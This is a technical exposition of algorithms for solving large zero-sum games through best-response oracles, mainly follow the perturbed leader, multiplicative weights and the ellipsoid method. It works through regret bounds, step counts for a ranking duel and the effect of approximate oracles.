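Kalai and Vempala define R as the largest absolute payoff. For payoffs between 0 and R, this is the same as the width, but their proof needs the width when payoffs can be both positive and negative.

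In the ranking duel with ten equally likely pages, two rankings that put no page in the same position differ in 20 entries, so D = 20. The payoff is a probability, so R = 1. If player 2 puts a page in position k, the ten entries of sₜ for that page add up to (k − ½)/10. The sum over all ten pages is 5, so A = 5.

**Playing one step ahead.** We ignore the noise for now and write b(G) for the best response to the total G. The imaginary player plays b(s₁ + … + sₜ) in round t. We prove by induction that over T rounds he earns at least as much as the best single strategy in hindsight.

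This is immediate for one round. Suppose it holds for T − 1 rounds, and let z be the best single strategy for all T rounds. Then the imaginary player has earned at least as much in the first T − 1 rounds as the best strategy for those rounds, and therefore at least as much as z. In round T he plays z, so he earns at least as much as z in total. In the matching-pennies example, the imaginary player wins every round after the first.

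To include the noise, we treat p as the payoff vector of an extra round before the first. Let x₀ be the player's move in this extra round. The induction then shows that

x₀·p + (imaginary player's earnings in rounds 1 to T) ≥ z·p + (z's earnings in rounds 1 to T).

So the noise makes the imaginary player worse off by at most (x₀ − z)·p, which is at most DL because x₀ and z are at most D apart and no coordinate of p exceeds L.

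**The real player does almost as well as the imaginary player.** In round t, the real player calls the oracle on G + p and the imaginary player calls it on G + sₜ + p. Each input is a random point in a cube of side L, and the second cube is the first one shifted by sₜ.

A random point of the first cube can lie outside the second only if some coordinate i is within |sₜ(i)| of a particular end of its range. This has probability at most |sₜ(i)|/L for each coordinate, so the point lies outside with probability at most A/L, and the cubes share at least a fraction 1 − A/L of their volume. On the shared part, the oracle receives the same inputs with the same probabilities, so both players have the same expected payoff. On the rest, their payoffs differ by at most R. The real player's expected payoff per round is therefore at most RA/L below the imaginary player's.

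Adding the two parts gives

expected regret ≤ DL + RAT/L.

More noise makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The bound is smallest at L = √(RAT/D), where both terms equal √(DRAT), so the expected regret is at most 2√(DRAT).

If both players have the same D, R and A, the expected error of their average strategies is at most 4√(DRA/T). They therefore need at most 16DRA/ε² rounds to reach an expected error of ε. In the ranking duel with ten equally likely pages, this bound is 1,600/ε², or 160,000 rounds at ε = 0.1 and 16 million at ε = 0.01.

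No rule of play can keep its regret below order √T against every opponent. Suppose player 2 tosses a fair coin in every round of matching pennies. Player 1 expects to win T/2 of the T rounds whatever he does. But heads and tails rarely come up equally often, and always playing the more frequent side would have won about T/2 + 0.4√T rounds on average. A faster method for solving games has to use the fact that the solver controls both players.

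The proof uses the same noise p in every round, which gives the same expected payoffs as fresh noise if the opponent's moves are fixed in advance. In a simulated game, each player reacts to the other's past moves, so an opponent could work out a fixed p from earlier moves and predict the player's next move. The algorithm therefore draws new noise in every round.

Kalai and Vempala describe three useful variants:

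- Hannan's original noise grows with √t, so the player doesn't need to know T in advance. With the best constant, this multiplies the regret bound by √2.
- In the lazy version, the player draws a random grid once and calls the oracle on the only grid point inside his current cube. As long as that point stays the same, he repeats his last move without a new call. With 16 million rounds of the ranking duel, he needs a new call in at most one round in 400. The guarantee holds only against an opponent who does not react to the player's moves, so it does not carry over directly to a solver with two learning players.
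- If all vectors are non-negative, a player who minimises can use noise from a two-sided exponential distribution. With n coordinates, his regret is at most 4√(KAD(1 + ln n)) + 4AD(1 + ln n), where K is the total cost of his best single strategy. In a game with value v, K is at most vT, so this version is much better when the value is close to 0.

### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights is another well-known rule with low regret. The player gives every pure strategy a weight, starting at 1, and plays each one with probability proportional to its weight. After each round he multiplies the weight of strategy i by exp(η a(i)), where a(i) is what i would have earned in that round and η is a small step size.

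Suppose there are N strategies and the payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the player expects to earn u in some round, the total weight grows in that round by a factor of at most exp(ηu + η²/8), by a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding. After T rounds, the total is therefore at most N exp(η × earnings + η²T/8). It is also at least the weight of the best strategy, which is exp(η × best total). Taking logarithms gives

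regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and the best choice of η makes the right-hand side √(T ln N/2).

For the ranking duel with ten pages, ln N is 15.1, so multiplicative weights needs about 30/ε² rounds, while follow the perturbed leader needs 1,600/ε². But multiplicative weights updates 3,628,800 weights per player in every round, or about 11 billion over all rounds at ε = 0.1. At the same ε, follow the perturbed leader solves 160,000 assignment problems per player. Each takes about 1,000 steps if we ignore constants, so the total is 160 million steps per player.

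The gap grows quickly with the size of the game. For Blotto with 100 troops and 10 battlefields, multiplicative weights would need 34 terabytes to store its weights, while follow the perturbed leader stores 1,010 numbers. Hazan and Koren give multiplicative weights a total running time of roughly N/ε².

In some games, such as those played on paths through a network, a player can sample from the right distribution without storing the weights, but each type of structure needs its own method. For rankings, the total weight is the permanent of a matrix, and computing permanents exactly is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Follow the perturbed leader needs only a routine for the assignment problem in this case.

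Xiao (2015) shows that follow the perturbed leader and multiplicative weights are identical for one kind of noise. If every pure strategy gets its own noise term −ln(−ln u)/η, where u is uniform between 0 and 1, then strategy i has the highest total after the noise is added with probability proportional to exp(η × its total before noise), which is the multiplicative weights rule. Follow the perturbed leader saves computation by putting the noise on the coordinates instead, so that 3.6 million rankings share 100 random numbers.

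### Several noisy replies per round

The noise defines a mixed strategy, and a single noisy reply is one random draw from it. Immorlica and colleagues use a version that Kalai and Vempala call "follow the expected leader". In each round, the player draws several noise vectors, calls the oracle once for each, and plays the average of the replies.

With N replies, the round's payoff differs from its expected value by more than a fraction δ of the payoff range with probability at most 2exp(−2δ²N). Immorlica and colleagues choose N large enough that such a large deviation is unlikely in any round, which turns a bound on expected regret into one that holds with high probability. For 10,000 rounds, δ = 0.01 and 99% confidence, each round needs about 72,500 replies.

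If both players move simultaneously and draw fresh noise each round, such precision is unnecessary because lucky and unlucky draws in different rounds largely cancel out. With one reply per round, the randomness of the draws changes the average payoff over 10,000 rounds by at most 0.016 with 99% confidence.

Several replies per round are necessary when one player answers the other's mixed strategy directly. If player 1 follows the perturbed leader and player 2 plays a best response to his mixed strategy in every round, her expected regret is at most zero, so only his regret contributes to the error. But his mixed strategy exists only as a procedure that draws noise and calls an oracle, so she has to estimate it from a sample. She must not answer the move he actually makes, because in matching pennies, for example, she would then win every round.

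*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) solves a large game this way to find the most accurate classifier that treats every subgroup in a very large collection nearly equally. Subgroups matter because a classifier that accepts or rejects loan applicants may make mistakes equally often for men and women, and for old and young people, but far more often for older women.

In the game, the Learner picks a classifier and the Auditor picks a subgroup. The Learner wants to minimize the payoff, which is the classifier's error rate plus a penalty that grows with its unfairness to that subgroup. The Auditor may also pick no subgroup, in which case there is no penalty.

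There may be infinitely many classifiers, but on a data set of n people each one assigns n yes-or-no labels. The Learner therefore adds noise to n numbers, the costs of labelling each person "yes". His oracle is a learning algorithm that finds the classifier with the lowest total cost. In each round, the Auditor draws a sample of the Learner's noisy classifiers and uses her own oracle to find the subgroup they treat worst.

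Given both oracles, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and returns a randomised classifier. With high probability, its error rate is within ν of the best possible, and its unfairness to any subgroup exceeds the permitted level by at most a constant times ν. Finding the worst-treated subgroup is intractable in the worst case, even for simple kinds of subgroups, so in practice heuristic learning methods must replace the oracles.

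Follow the perturbed leader can also serve as a subroutine. In *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), a forecaster uses it in every round to find an approximate minimax strategy for a new zero-sum game.

### Using the last round instead of the average

The guarantee applies to the average strategies over all rounds. The last move is one pure strategy, which may be easy to beat. In the duel with three equally likely items, for example, every fixed ranking is easy to beat.

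The mixed strategy that the last move was drawn from may also be poor. In matching pennies, when player 1's total favours heads, he plays heads more often. Player 2's total then shifts towards tails, so she plays tails more often. This in turn shifts player 1's total towards tails. The probabilities tend to circle around ½ without settling there, but their averages approach ½.

Chen and Lu (2018), in *Playing Stackelberg Opinion Optimization with Randomized Algorithms for Combinatorial Strategies*, avoid storing the average strategy. In their game, two campaigns each choose k people in a social network whose opinions they want to change. The algorithm picks a round uniformly at random in advance, runs up to that round, and returns its move from that round, which has the same distribution as a move drawn from the average strategy.

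If the strategy will be used repeatedly, it is better to keep the whole run. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* draws from the average strategy by picking a random round, restoring the total from that round, and calling the oracle with fresh noise. A player who wants a short list of pure strategies can sample them from the average strategy, as in Lipton and Young's proof, with a small additional error.

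### Badly scaled noise

Too little noise leaves the player predictable, and too much makes him ignore what he has learned. The table shows player 1's expected regret over 100 rounds of matching pennies against an opponent who alternates, as in the earlier example, and against one who always plays heads.

| L | Regret against the alternating opponent | Regret against "always heads" |
|---|---|---|
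| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 7.07 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 45 |

The middle row uses the formula L = √(RAT/D). With L = 0.5, the noise can never overturn a lead of ½, so the alternating opponent wins every round. With L = 1,000, the player still shows tails almost half the time after 100 rounds of heads.

The noise must also match the units of the payoffs. If a programmer changes the payoff unit from thousands of dollars to dollars and forgets to multiply L by 1,000, the noise becomes far too small.

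A cube has the same width in every direction, so a correct L can still be too large for some coordinates. In a ranking duel with ten pages and 10,000 rounds, L is at least 50. A page that users want 0.1% of the time adds at most 0.001 per round to any entry, so its entries reach at most 10, and the noise largely determines its position in the ranking. The regret bound still holds because the page hardly affects the payoff.

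### Inputs that are no strategy of the opponent

Follow the perturbed leader calls the oracle on the perturbed payoffs G + p, which may not correspond to any mixed strategy of the opponent. This is harmless if the oracle accepts arbitrary weights, as Blotto's dynamic program and the assignment algorithm do, but faster special-purpose routines may fail. For example, if each additional troop on a battlefield earns less than the one before, a player can find a best response by placing troops one at a time wherever the next one earns most. Noise on the individual marginals can break this pattern of diminishing returns, and the routine may then return a poor division of troops.

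Negative numbers cause a similar problem. In a network game where a player wants the shortest path, two-sided noise can make the total length of a loop negative, and standard shortest-path algorithms then fail. Kalai and Vempala suggest adding a large fixed cost to every link at the start, or using an algorithm designed for the problem.

An oracle may accept only genuine strategies of the opponent, such as a list of her past moves with their probabilities. The solver can then apply the noise to the opponent's moves instead of the payoffs. In the box game, the searcher counts how often the hider has used each box and adds a random non-negative number to each count. Dividing the new counts by their sum gives a valid mixed strategy for the hider, so the searcher's sorting routine still works.

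This is more complicated for marginals, because adding independent noise to a doubly stochastic table generally makes its rows and columns add up to different totals. Immorlica and colleagues assume that the oracle accepts any non-negative vector, but they mention that a barycentric spanner can be used to avoid this assumption. A barycentric spanner is a small set of strategies such that every other strategy is a linear combination of them with coefficients between −1 and 1. If the noise is a sum of random non-negative multiples of these strategies, the input to the oracle is always a multiple of some mixed strategy.

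Syrgkanis, Krishnamurthy and Schapire (2016), in *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Learning*, apply the same idea to learning which of many decision rules to follow. They add a random sequence of invented opponent moves to the history and call the oracle on the longer list. Like the bound above, their regret bound has one term for the error that the invented moves cause and one for how much the player's choice changes between rounds. In their main algorithm the invented moves can have negative costs, so the oracle must accept negative costs.

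If a game cannot be described with few coordinates, every pure strategy needs its own noise term. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes a "smooth" oracle that finds the best response to payoffs with such noise. With one oracle call per round, follow the perturbed leader has regret of order √(T ln N) over T rounds with N strategies. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) relies on the same assumption. Chen and colleagues' motivating example is a debate between two language models, where a pure strategy is a whole text. In their experiments they had to approximate the noise, and adding it improved the outcome of the debates in some settings.

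## One game solved both ways, with the steps counted

The ranking duel with ten items is small enough to count every step of both methods. 100 marginals describe a mixed strategy, and solving one assignment problem gives a best response. The counts below hold for any probabilities d(i) that the user wants item i.

### Rounds of follow the perturbed leader

By the regret bound, an expected error of ε takes at most 16DRA/ε² rounds. Kalai and Vempala state the bound for a player who minimises costs. *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (2014) proves it for a player who maximises rewards, so the bound applies to both players in the duel.

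D is 20 and R is 1, as for equally likely items, but A depends on the d(i). If the opponent puts item i in position k, the payoff vector's entries for that item are d(i) in the k − 1 better positions, d(i)/2 in position k and 0 in the worse positions. These entries add up to d(i)(k − ½), which is at most 9.5 d(i). Since the d(i) add up to 1, A is at most 9.5, rounded up here to 10. The bound is then 16 × 20 × 1 × 10/ε² = 3,200/ε² rounds, twice the figure for ten equally likely items.

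### Steps of the ellipsoid method

Every row and column of a doubly stochastic table adds up to 1, so the 81 entries where the first nine rows and first nine columns meet determine the rest. These 81 free marginals and the variable U give dimension n = 82. The step bound is 2n(n + 1) ln(R/r), where R is now the radius of the starting ball and r is the radius of a ball of good points.

The 81 marginals lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most 9, so their squares also add up to at most 9. Since U² is at most 1, a ball of radius √10 around the origin contains every feasible point worth considering.

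To find r, we average optimal marginals, with weight 1 − ε, and the table whose entries are all 1/10, with weight ε. Every entry is then at least ε/10, and the guarantee drops by at most ε/2 because the value of this symmetric game is ½. We then shift the 81 marginals and U by a vector of length r. The entry for item 10 in position 10 can change the most, by up to 9r, so r = ε/90 keeps every entry non-negative. The shift changes the payoff against any ranking by at most 9r = ε/10. If U starts 0.8ε below the value, every shifted point is feasible and within ε of the value.

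The bound is therefore

2 × 82 × 83 × ln(90√10/ε) ≈ 13,612 × (5.65 + ln(1/ε)).

Each further decimal digit adds 13,612 × ln 10 ≈ 31,300 steps. Boyd's Stanford lecture slides, *Ellipsoid Method*, give the same rate as 0.72/n² bits of accuracy per step. A decimal digit is 3.32 bits, so this also comes to about 31,000 steps per digit.

### Work, memory and the crossing point

In each round of follow the perturbed leader, each player draws 100 random numbers, adds them to the total, solves an assignment problem and updates the total. If solving an assignment problem takes 10³ operations, the round takes about 2,600 operations for the two players together.

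An ellipsoid step first fills in the missing row and column and checks the signs of the 100 marginals. If none is negative, it solves one assignment problem to find player 2's best reply. Updating the matrix costs far more than these checks. Bland, Goldfarb and Todd (1981), in *The Ellipsoid Method: A Survey*, put the update at about 2n² operations, which is 13,448 here. The whole step costs about 14,700. At a billion operations per second, the worst-case bounds are:

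| ε | Perturbed leader: rounds | Time | Ellipsoid: steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 320,000 | 0.8 s | 108,000 | 1.6 s |
| 0.01 | 32 million | 83 s | 140,000 | 2.1 s |
| 0.000001 | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 260 years | 265,000 | 3.9 s |

The two bounds on the number of steps are equal at ε ≈ 0.18. An ellipsoid step takes almost six times as much work as a round, so the bounds on total work are equal at a smaller ε, about 0.07. These estimates are rough, since real assignment algorithms have their own constant factors and processors update matrices very efficiently.

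Follow the perturbed leader stores 400 numbers, made up of a running total and a table of average play for each player. It doesn't need the list of 32 million rankings, because the averages are marginals, which can be decomposed into a mixed strategy over rankings. The ellipsoid method stores a matrix with 6,724 entries.

With fifty items, the ellipsoid method works in 49² + 1 = 2,402 dimensions, and each further digit costs 26.6 million steps. For follow the perturbed leader, D is 100 and A at most 50, so the bound is 80,000/ε² rounds. The same way of counting gives:

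| ε | Perturbed leader: rounds | Time | Ellipsoid: steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 million | 35 minutes | 139 million | 19 days |
| 0.01 | 800 million | 2.5 days | 166 million | 22 days |
| 0.000001 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 670,000 years | 272 million | 37 days |

The two bounds on total work are now equal at ε ≈ 0.003. For m items, the ellipsoid bound grows roughly as m⁸ and the bound for follow the perturbed leader as m⁵/ε², so at any fixed accuracy, adding items favours the second method. The matrix now has 5.8 million entries and takes 46 megabytes, while the four tables take 80 kilobytes.

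### How loose the bounds are

All these figures are upper bounds, and a closer analysis of the ten-item duel lowers the one for follow the perturbed leader ninefold. Subtracting d(i)/2 from every entry for item i changes every ranking's score by the same amount, so it affects neither the best responses nor the regret. The entries are then d(i)/2, 0 or −d(i)/2, and A falls to 4.5. The noise also adds less than DL = 20L to the regret. It adds at most 10L to any ranking's score and an average of 5L to the best fixed ranking's score, so the expected loss from it is at most 5L. The regret is then at most 5L + 4.5T/L, which leads to 360/ε² rounds. That is 36,000 rounds at ε = 0.1, and the two methods now need equal total work at ε ≈ 0.02.

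The ellipsoid bound has less slack per step. In 82 dimensions a step removes only about 0.6% of the volume, and according to *The ellipsoid method redux* (2023), deeper cuts did little to improve practical performance. Bland and colleagues tried several kinds of deeper cut and found that on average they passed the centre by only about 1/n of the distance to the edge. If every cut were that deep, each step would multiply the volume by (n − 1)/(n + 1). Each further digit of accuracy would then take about 7,700 steps instead of 31,300, which is still a long run.

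A run can stop long before it reaches either bound. If the ten items are equally likely and the ellipsoid method starts from a ball centred on the table with all entries 1/10, its first centre has the optimal marginals, and one best-response call is enough to verify this.

Rounding can also make the ellipsoid method fail before it reaches the bound. Bland and colleagues warn that with the simple update formula, rounding errors almost always spoil the matrix, and the formula may then require the square root of a negative number. They recommend updating a factorisation of the matrix instead, which takes 2n² operations, the figure used above. *Geometric Algorithms and Combinatorial Optimization* (Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver, 1993) proves that a rounded version is correct if it carries enough digits. For the 100 sign conditions on the 81 marginals alone, its formula requires more than 20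 billion binary digits per number. The book calls such demands "hardly satisfiable in practice". A solver can still use ordinary arithmetic if it checks the final answer.

### Three rounds by hand

The duel with three equally likely items is small enough to work through by hand. Two rankings differ in at most six entries, so D = 6. No ranking beats another with probability above 2/3, so the payoff range is R = 1/3. With A = 1.5 and a planned run of T = 12 rounds, the formula L = √(RAT/D) gives L = 1.

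Successive pairs of decimals of π (0.14, 0.15, 0.92 and so on) can serve as the noise. They fill player 1's table row by row, then player 2's, with new pairs each round. Player 2 adds up what each placement would have earned her and looks for the largest total, which is the same as minimising player 1's payoff.

Round 1 has no history, so the noise alone determines each player's ranking. Player 1's best total is 0.79 + 0.35 + 0.92 = 2.06, for the ranking 321. Player 2's best ranking is 123.

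In round 2, player 1 adds what each placement would have earned against 123 to his new noise:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.17 + 0.19 | 0 + 0.71 | 0 + 0.69 |
| Item 2 | 0.33 + 0.39 | 0.17 + 0.93 | 0 + 0.75 |
| Item 3 | 0.33 + 0.10 | 0.33 + 0.58 | 0.17 + 0.20 |

The best choice is 231, with a total of about 2.33. Player 2 also plays 231. In round 3, 231 again has the highest past payoff for player 1, but 213 has the highest total once the noise is added, so he plays 213. Player 2 plays 123.

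The table below shows player 1's average play, including after nine more rounds that use the next decimals. Each cell in the item columns lists the shares of positions 1, 2 and 3. The fifth column is the sum of the nine marginals' distances from 1/3, the only optimal value for each.

| Rounds | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Distance from 1/3 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.333 |
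| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.67 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.444 |
| 12 | 0.17, 0.33, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.25, 0.08 | 0.17, 0.42, 0.42 | 1.33 | 0.458 |

The averages move quickly towards 1/3 at first and then slow down, and the guarantee falls back to 0.417 after round 4. The regret bound for 12 rounds allows an error of 2, six times the payoff range, but the actual error of player 1's average is 0.042.

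### Certifying an answer with two calls

A user doesn't have to trust the bounds, the noise or the arithmetic, because one best-response call for each player checks the answer. For player 1's 12-round average, this table shows what he earns on each item, in units of 1/72, depending on where player 2 puts it:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Item 2 | 8 | 19 | 23 |
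| Item 3 | 2 | 9 | 19 |

Player 2 wants to pick one entry from each row and column with the smallest total. The oracle returns 312, which gives 2 + 8 + 23 = 33, so player 1 guarantees 33/72 ≈ 0.458. The second call finds player 1's best reply to player 2's 12-round average, which earns him 38/72 ≈ 0.528. The two numbers differ by less than 0.07, so both strategies are 0.07-minimax. This duel is symmetric and has value ½, so each call alone also gives the exact error of one strategy.

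The certificate depends on the oracle finding a true best response, which a user can also check. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 get the numbers 2, 7 and 2, and positions 1, 2 and 3 get the numbers 0, 6 and 16. These numbers correspond to α and β in the compact linear program. An item's number plus a position's number never exceeds the entry in the table, so every reply leaves player 1 with at least 2 + 7 + 2 + 0 + 6 + 16 = 33. Many assignment algorithms produce such numbers as a by-product. With ten items, the check takes 100 comparisons.

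To prepare for the two calls, follow the perturbed leader only has to count how often each item has been in each position and divide by the number of rounds. Repeating the calls every hundred rounds adds about 1% to the computation and protects against an unlucky run, since the regret bound limits only the expected error.

For the ellipsoid method, the solver takes the best feasible centre, a table whose rows and columns may not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding. It decomposes the table into rankings, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and recomputes the marginals from that list, so that the calls test a strategy a player can use. In a symmetric duel, player 2 can use the same list. In other games, the solver first recovers player 2's strategy from the stored replies.

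Even with fifty items, the compact linear program for the ranking duel has only 2,600 variables and 2,600 constraints, so in practice solving it is the sensible way to play this game. Here it provides an independent test, because its optimum must lie between the two certified numbers. If it doesn't, at least one of the programs or oracles contains an error.

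## When the best response is only approximate

The step counts and certificates so far assume a routine that finds an exact best response. In some games finding one is NP-hard, so a solver has to use a routine that returns an approximate one. The loss of accuracy depends on the kind of error the routine makes and on which method calls it.

### Additive and multiplicative error

A reply has additive error δ if its payoff is within δ of the best reply's. It has multiplicative error α if its payoff is within a factor α of the best reply's. Player 2 wants payoffs to be low, so a reply of hers with multiplicative error α gives player 1 at most α times what her best reply would.

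The compression duel of Immorlica and colleagues is an example where a best response can be computed up to an additive error. Each player picks a binary tree with the items at its leaves, and the player whose tree has the requested item closer to the root wins. A tree with given leaf depths exists if the numbers 2^(−depth) add up to at most 1. For example, three items can have depths 1, 2 and 2 because ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1. To find a best response, a player chooses depths for the items that maximize the chance of winning while keeping this sum at most 1. This is a knapsack problem, and a known approximation scheme comes within a factor 1 + δ of the best choice, for any δ > 0, in time polynomial in the number of items and 1/δ. The chance of winning is at most 1, so the additive error is at most δ.

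Hellerstein and colleagues give an example of multiplicative error, a box game in which the searcher can open some boxes only after others. Finding her best reply is a scheduling problem in which each box is a job, the cost of opening it is the job's length, and the probability that it holds the hidden object is the job's importance. The constraints on the order make the problem NP-hard, but several fast algorithms find an order that costs at most twice the minimum.

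Suppose the responding player minimizes a payoff between 0 and 1. A reply within a factor of 1 + δ of the best one then has an additive error of at most δ. The converse fails when the best payoff is small, since an additive error of 0.01 is a factor of 1.02 if the best reply gives a payoff of 0.5, but a factor of 2 if it gives 0.01.

Multiplicative guarantees also depend on where zero lies on the payoff scale. Suppose player 2's best reply gives a payoff of −0.2. A reply within a factor of 2 would need a payoff of at most −0.4, which is impossible because no reply gives less than −0.2. *Branch-and-Cut for Computing Approximate Equilibria of Mixed-Integer Generalized Nash Games* (2025), which allows both kinds of error at once, therefore assumes that best-response values are never negative. The same assumption applies to every multiplicative guarantee below.

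### The ellipsoid method with approximate replies

Suppose player 1 has n strategies, player 2 has exponentially many, and player 2's best-response routine has multiplicative error α. At a centre (p, U), a reply that gives player 1 less than U still yields a valid cut. If the reply gives player 1 at least U, the separation oracle accepts the centre, possibly wrongly, because a better reply might have given player 1 less than U.

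In the game with two boxes of costs 1 and 2, suppose the centre is p = 0.294, U = 0.79. Opening box 1 first gives a payoff of 0.804 and opening box 2 first gives 0.765, which is below U, so the centre is not feasible. A routine with α = 1.1 may return the order with payoff 0.804, and the oracle then accepts the centre because 0.804 is above U. The best reply still gives at least 0.804/1.1 = 0.731, so p guarantees at least U/α = 0.718.

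A wrong answer therefore overstates a guarantee by at most a factor α, and it never removes a strategy that achieves the value v. The ellipsoid method still reaches an accepted centre with U ≥ v − ε, and the strategy p at that centre guarantees at least (v − ε)/α.

Player 2's strategy again comes from the small game formed by the stored replies. Let v_J be the value of that game. As with an exact routine, the run reaches an accepted centre with U ≥ v_J − ε. Since U/α is a guarantee in the full game, U ≤ αv. Hence v_J ≤ αv + ε, so player 2's strategy also loses a factor of α.

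Hellerstein and colleagues prove the result without the ε for games whose payoffs are positive whole numbers. Player 1's strategy guarantees at least v/α, and player 2's strategy limits player 1's payoff to at most αv. They call such strategies α-optimal. The running time is polynomial in n and the logarithm of the largest payoff. If the best response has an additive error δ, the same argument gives (ε + δ)-minimax strategies.

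Running the method longer cannot remove the oracle's error. The knapsack scheme can make δ as small as the user likes, but each call takes time polynomial in 1/δ. So the total time grows with a power of 1/ε, even though the number of ellipsoid steps still grows with log(1/ε).

An approximate best response also weakens the certificates. In the three-item duel, two exact calls placed the value between 0.458 and 0.528. If each call could be off by 0.01, these bounds would widen to 0.448 and 0.538.

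A factor-of-2 guarantee can also be of little use. In the box game with precedence constraints, suppose the hider uses each box with probability proportional to its cost. Every order then has the same expected cost, a little more than half the total cost of all the boxes, so the value of the game is more than half the total. Since no order costs more than the total, any permitted order is 2-optimal for the searcher, and this strategy is 2-optimal for the hider.

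The guarantee is more informative in what Hellerstein and colleagues call the regret version, where the payoff is the search cost divided by what the cost would have been had the searcher known the right box. With one box of cost 1, nine of cost 100, and no constraints on the order, searching in increasing order of cost gives a ratio of at most 9.01, while leaving the cost-1 box until last can give 901. The 2-approximate routine still works, because dividing each box's payoff by its own constant is equivalent to changing the hider's probabilities.

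### How additive errors add up in follow the perturbed leader

The regret proof for follow the perturbed leader uses an induction that replaces one best response with another once per round. If each response can fall short of the best by δ, these replacements add at most (T + 1)δ to the regret over T rounds, including one extra round that represents the noise. The rest of the proof stays the same, because it only needs the best-response routine to return the same response for the same input. The bound on average regret therefore rises by about δ, and if both players' routines err by δ, the guarantee for their average strategies worsens by about 2δ. *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* proves a similar bound, with a loss of 2δ per round for each player, that holds with high probability even when the opponent reacts to past moves.

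If player 1 uses multiplicative weights and player 2 responds directly to his mixed strategy, only the accuracy of her best-response routine matters. Her regret is at most δ per round, so if his side contributes an error of ε, the total error is at most ε + δ. *Approximation Algorithms for Smallest Intersecting Balls* (Zheng and Tan, 2024) uses a bound of this form in games that find the smallest ball touching every object in a set.

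All these bounds assume that the error stays at δ however large the input is. Immorlica and colleagues assume only that the oracle errs by at most ε on vectors whose entries lie between 0 and a bound B. The opponent's accumulated play soon exceeds B, so in round t the solver has to shrink it by a factor of about t, and an error of ε on the shrunken input becomes an error of about tε on the original. Over T rounds these errors add up to at most about T²ε, an average of about Tε per round.

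More rounds now have a cost. The regret from noise falls like 1/√T per round, while the error from the oracle grows like Tε. The two are of equal size when T is proportional to ε^(−2/3), and both are then proportional to ε^(1/3). This is the source of the cube root in their Lemma 2, which guarantees strategies with error

24 (ε max(n, n′))^(1/3) B² (nn′)^(2/3),

where n and n′ are the numbers of coordinates of the two players.

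For a compression duel with ten items and depths from 1 to 9, each player has 90 coordinates and B = 1. The error bound is then about 43,000 × ε^(1/3), so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires replies accurate to about 10⁻¹⁷, and the proof's formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds. Much of this comes from the proof allowing payoffs as large as 8,100, although the payoffs are probabilities and cannot exceed 1.

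A solver can avoid the cube root by increasing the precision as the total grows. Running the knapsack scheme with factor 1 + δ/t in round t keeps the additive error near δ, but later calls take longer. In *Efficient Online Linear Optimization with Approximation Algorithms*, Garber (2017) gives a milder requirement, a factor of about 1 + 1/√T ignoring constants, but notes that even this may make the scheme too slow.

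### Why a constant factor breaks the argument

An approximation factor such as 2 is different because the permitted error grows with the accumulated total. *Playing Games with Approximation Algorithms* (Kakade, Kalai and Ligett, 2007) gives an example with ten options. For the first 1,000 rounds, every option has a loss of 1. For the next 1,000 rounds, only option 1 has a loss of 1 and the others have a loss of 0. Then only option 2 has a loss of 1 for 1,000 rounds, and so on up to option 10.

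While option k is the one that incurs a loss, its total so far is at most 2,000 and every option's total is at least 1,000. A routine with α = 2 may therefore return option k in each of those rounds. The player then loses 1 in each of the 11,000 rounds, while any fixed option would have lost 2,000 in total. With 100 options she would lose 101,000 instead of 2,000, so her loss is not bounded by any fixed multiple of the loss from a fixed option.

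Adding noise does not help, because over 11,000 rounds noise of the usual order √T adds about 105 to each total, and option k is still within a factor of 3 of the leader.

The routine in this example is contrived, but Kakade and colleagues also construct a case with a standard algorithm. A company hires subcontractors every quarter to cover a fixed set of tasks and learns their prices only afterwards. The greedy algorithm, which keeps hiring whoever has the lowest price per new task covered, comes within a factor of about ln m of the cheapest cover for m tasks. Their construction has 1,000 subcontractors and 4,995 tasks, so that factor is about 8.5. Following the leader with this algorithm costs at least 0.1 per quarter on average, which is at least 25 times the 0.004 that one fixed pair of subcontractors costs.

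Kalai and Vempala showed that follow the perturbed leader still works with an approximation algorithm if its solution is within a factor α of the optimal one in every coordinate. The loss of such a reply is at most α times that of the best response in each round, not just in total, so the factor α enters the proof only once.

### Projecting onto an enlarged polytope

Kakade and colleagues found a method that works with any approximation algorithm. They measure success by α-regret, the player's average cost minus α times the average cost of the best fixed strategy. Their method relies on a comparison between the player's strategy polytope K and αK, the same polytope with every point multiplied by α. For any non-negative cost vector w, the approximation algorithm returns a strategy that costs at most α times the minimum over K. This bound equals the minimum over αK, so the algorithm does at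 least as well as an exact optimiser over αK.

The player keeps a point x and a mixed strategy that never costs more than x, whatever the cost vector. After each round she does the following:

1. She sees the cost vector w and computes z = x − ηw for a small step size η. This point would have been cheaper, but it may not correspond to any strategy.
2. She calls the routine with the weights x − z. If some weights are negative and the routine does not accept them, she sets them to zero and corrects the returned point afterwards.
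3. If the returned point is hardly cheaper than x under these weights, she stops and plays her current mixed strategy.
4. Otherwise she moves x a small fraction λ of the way towards the returned point, gives the new reply probability λ in her mixed strategy, and goes back to step 2.

When the loop stops, x is at most slightly farther from any point of αK than z was. The standard regret proof for gradient descent requires no other property of a projection. Although x may lie outside the polytope, the player plays a mixed strategy instead of x, and its loss is no greater than that of x.

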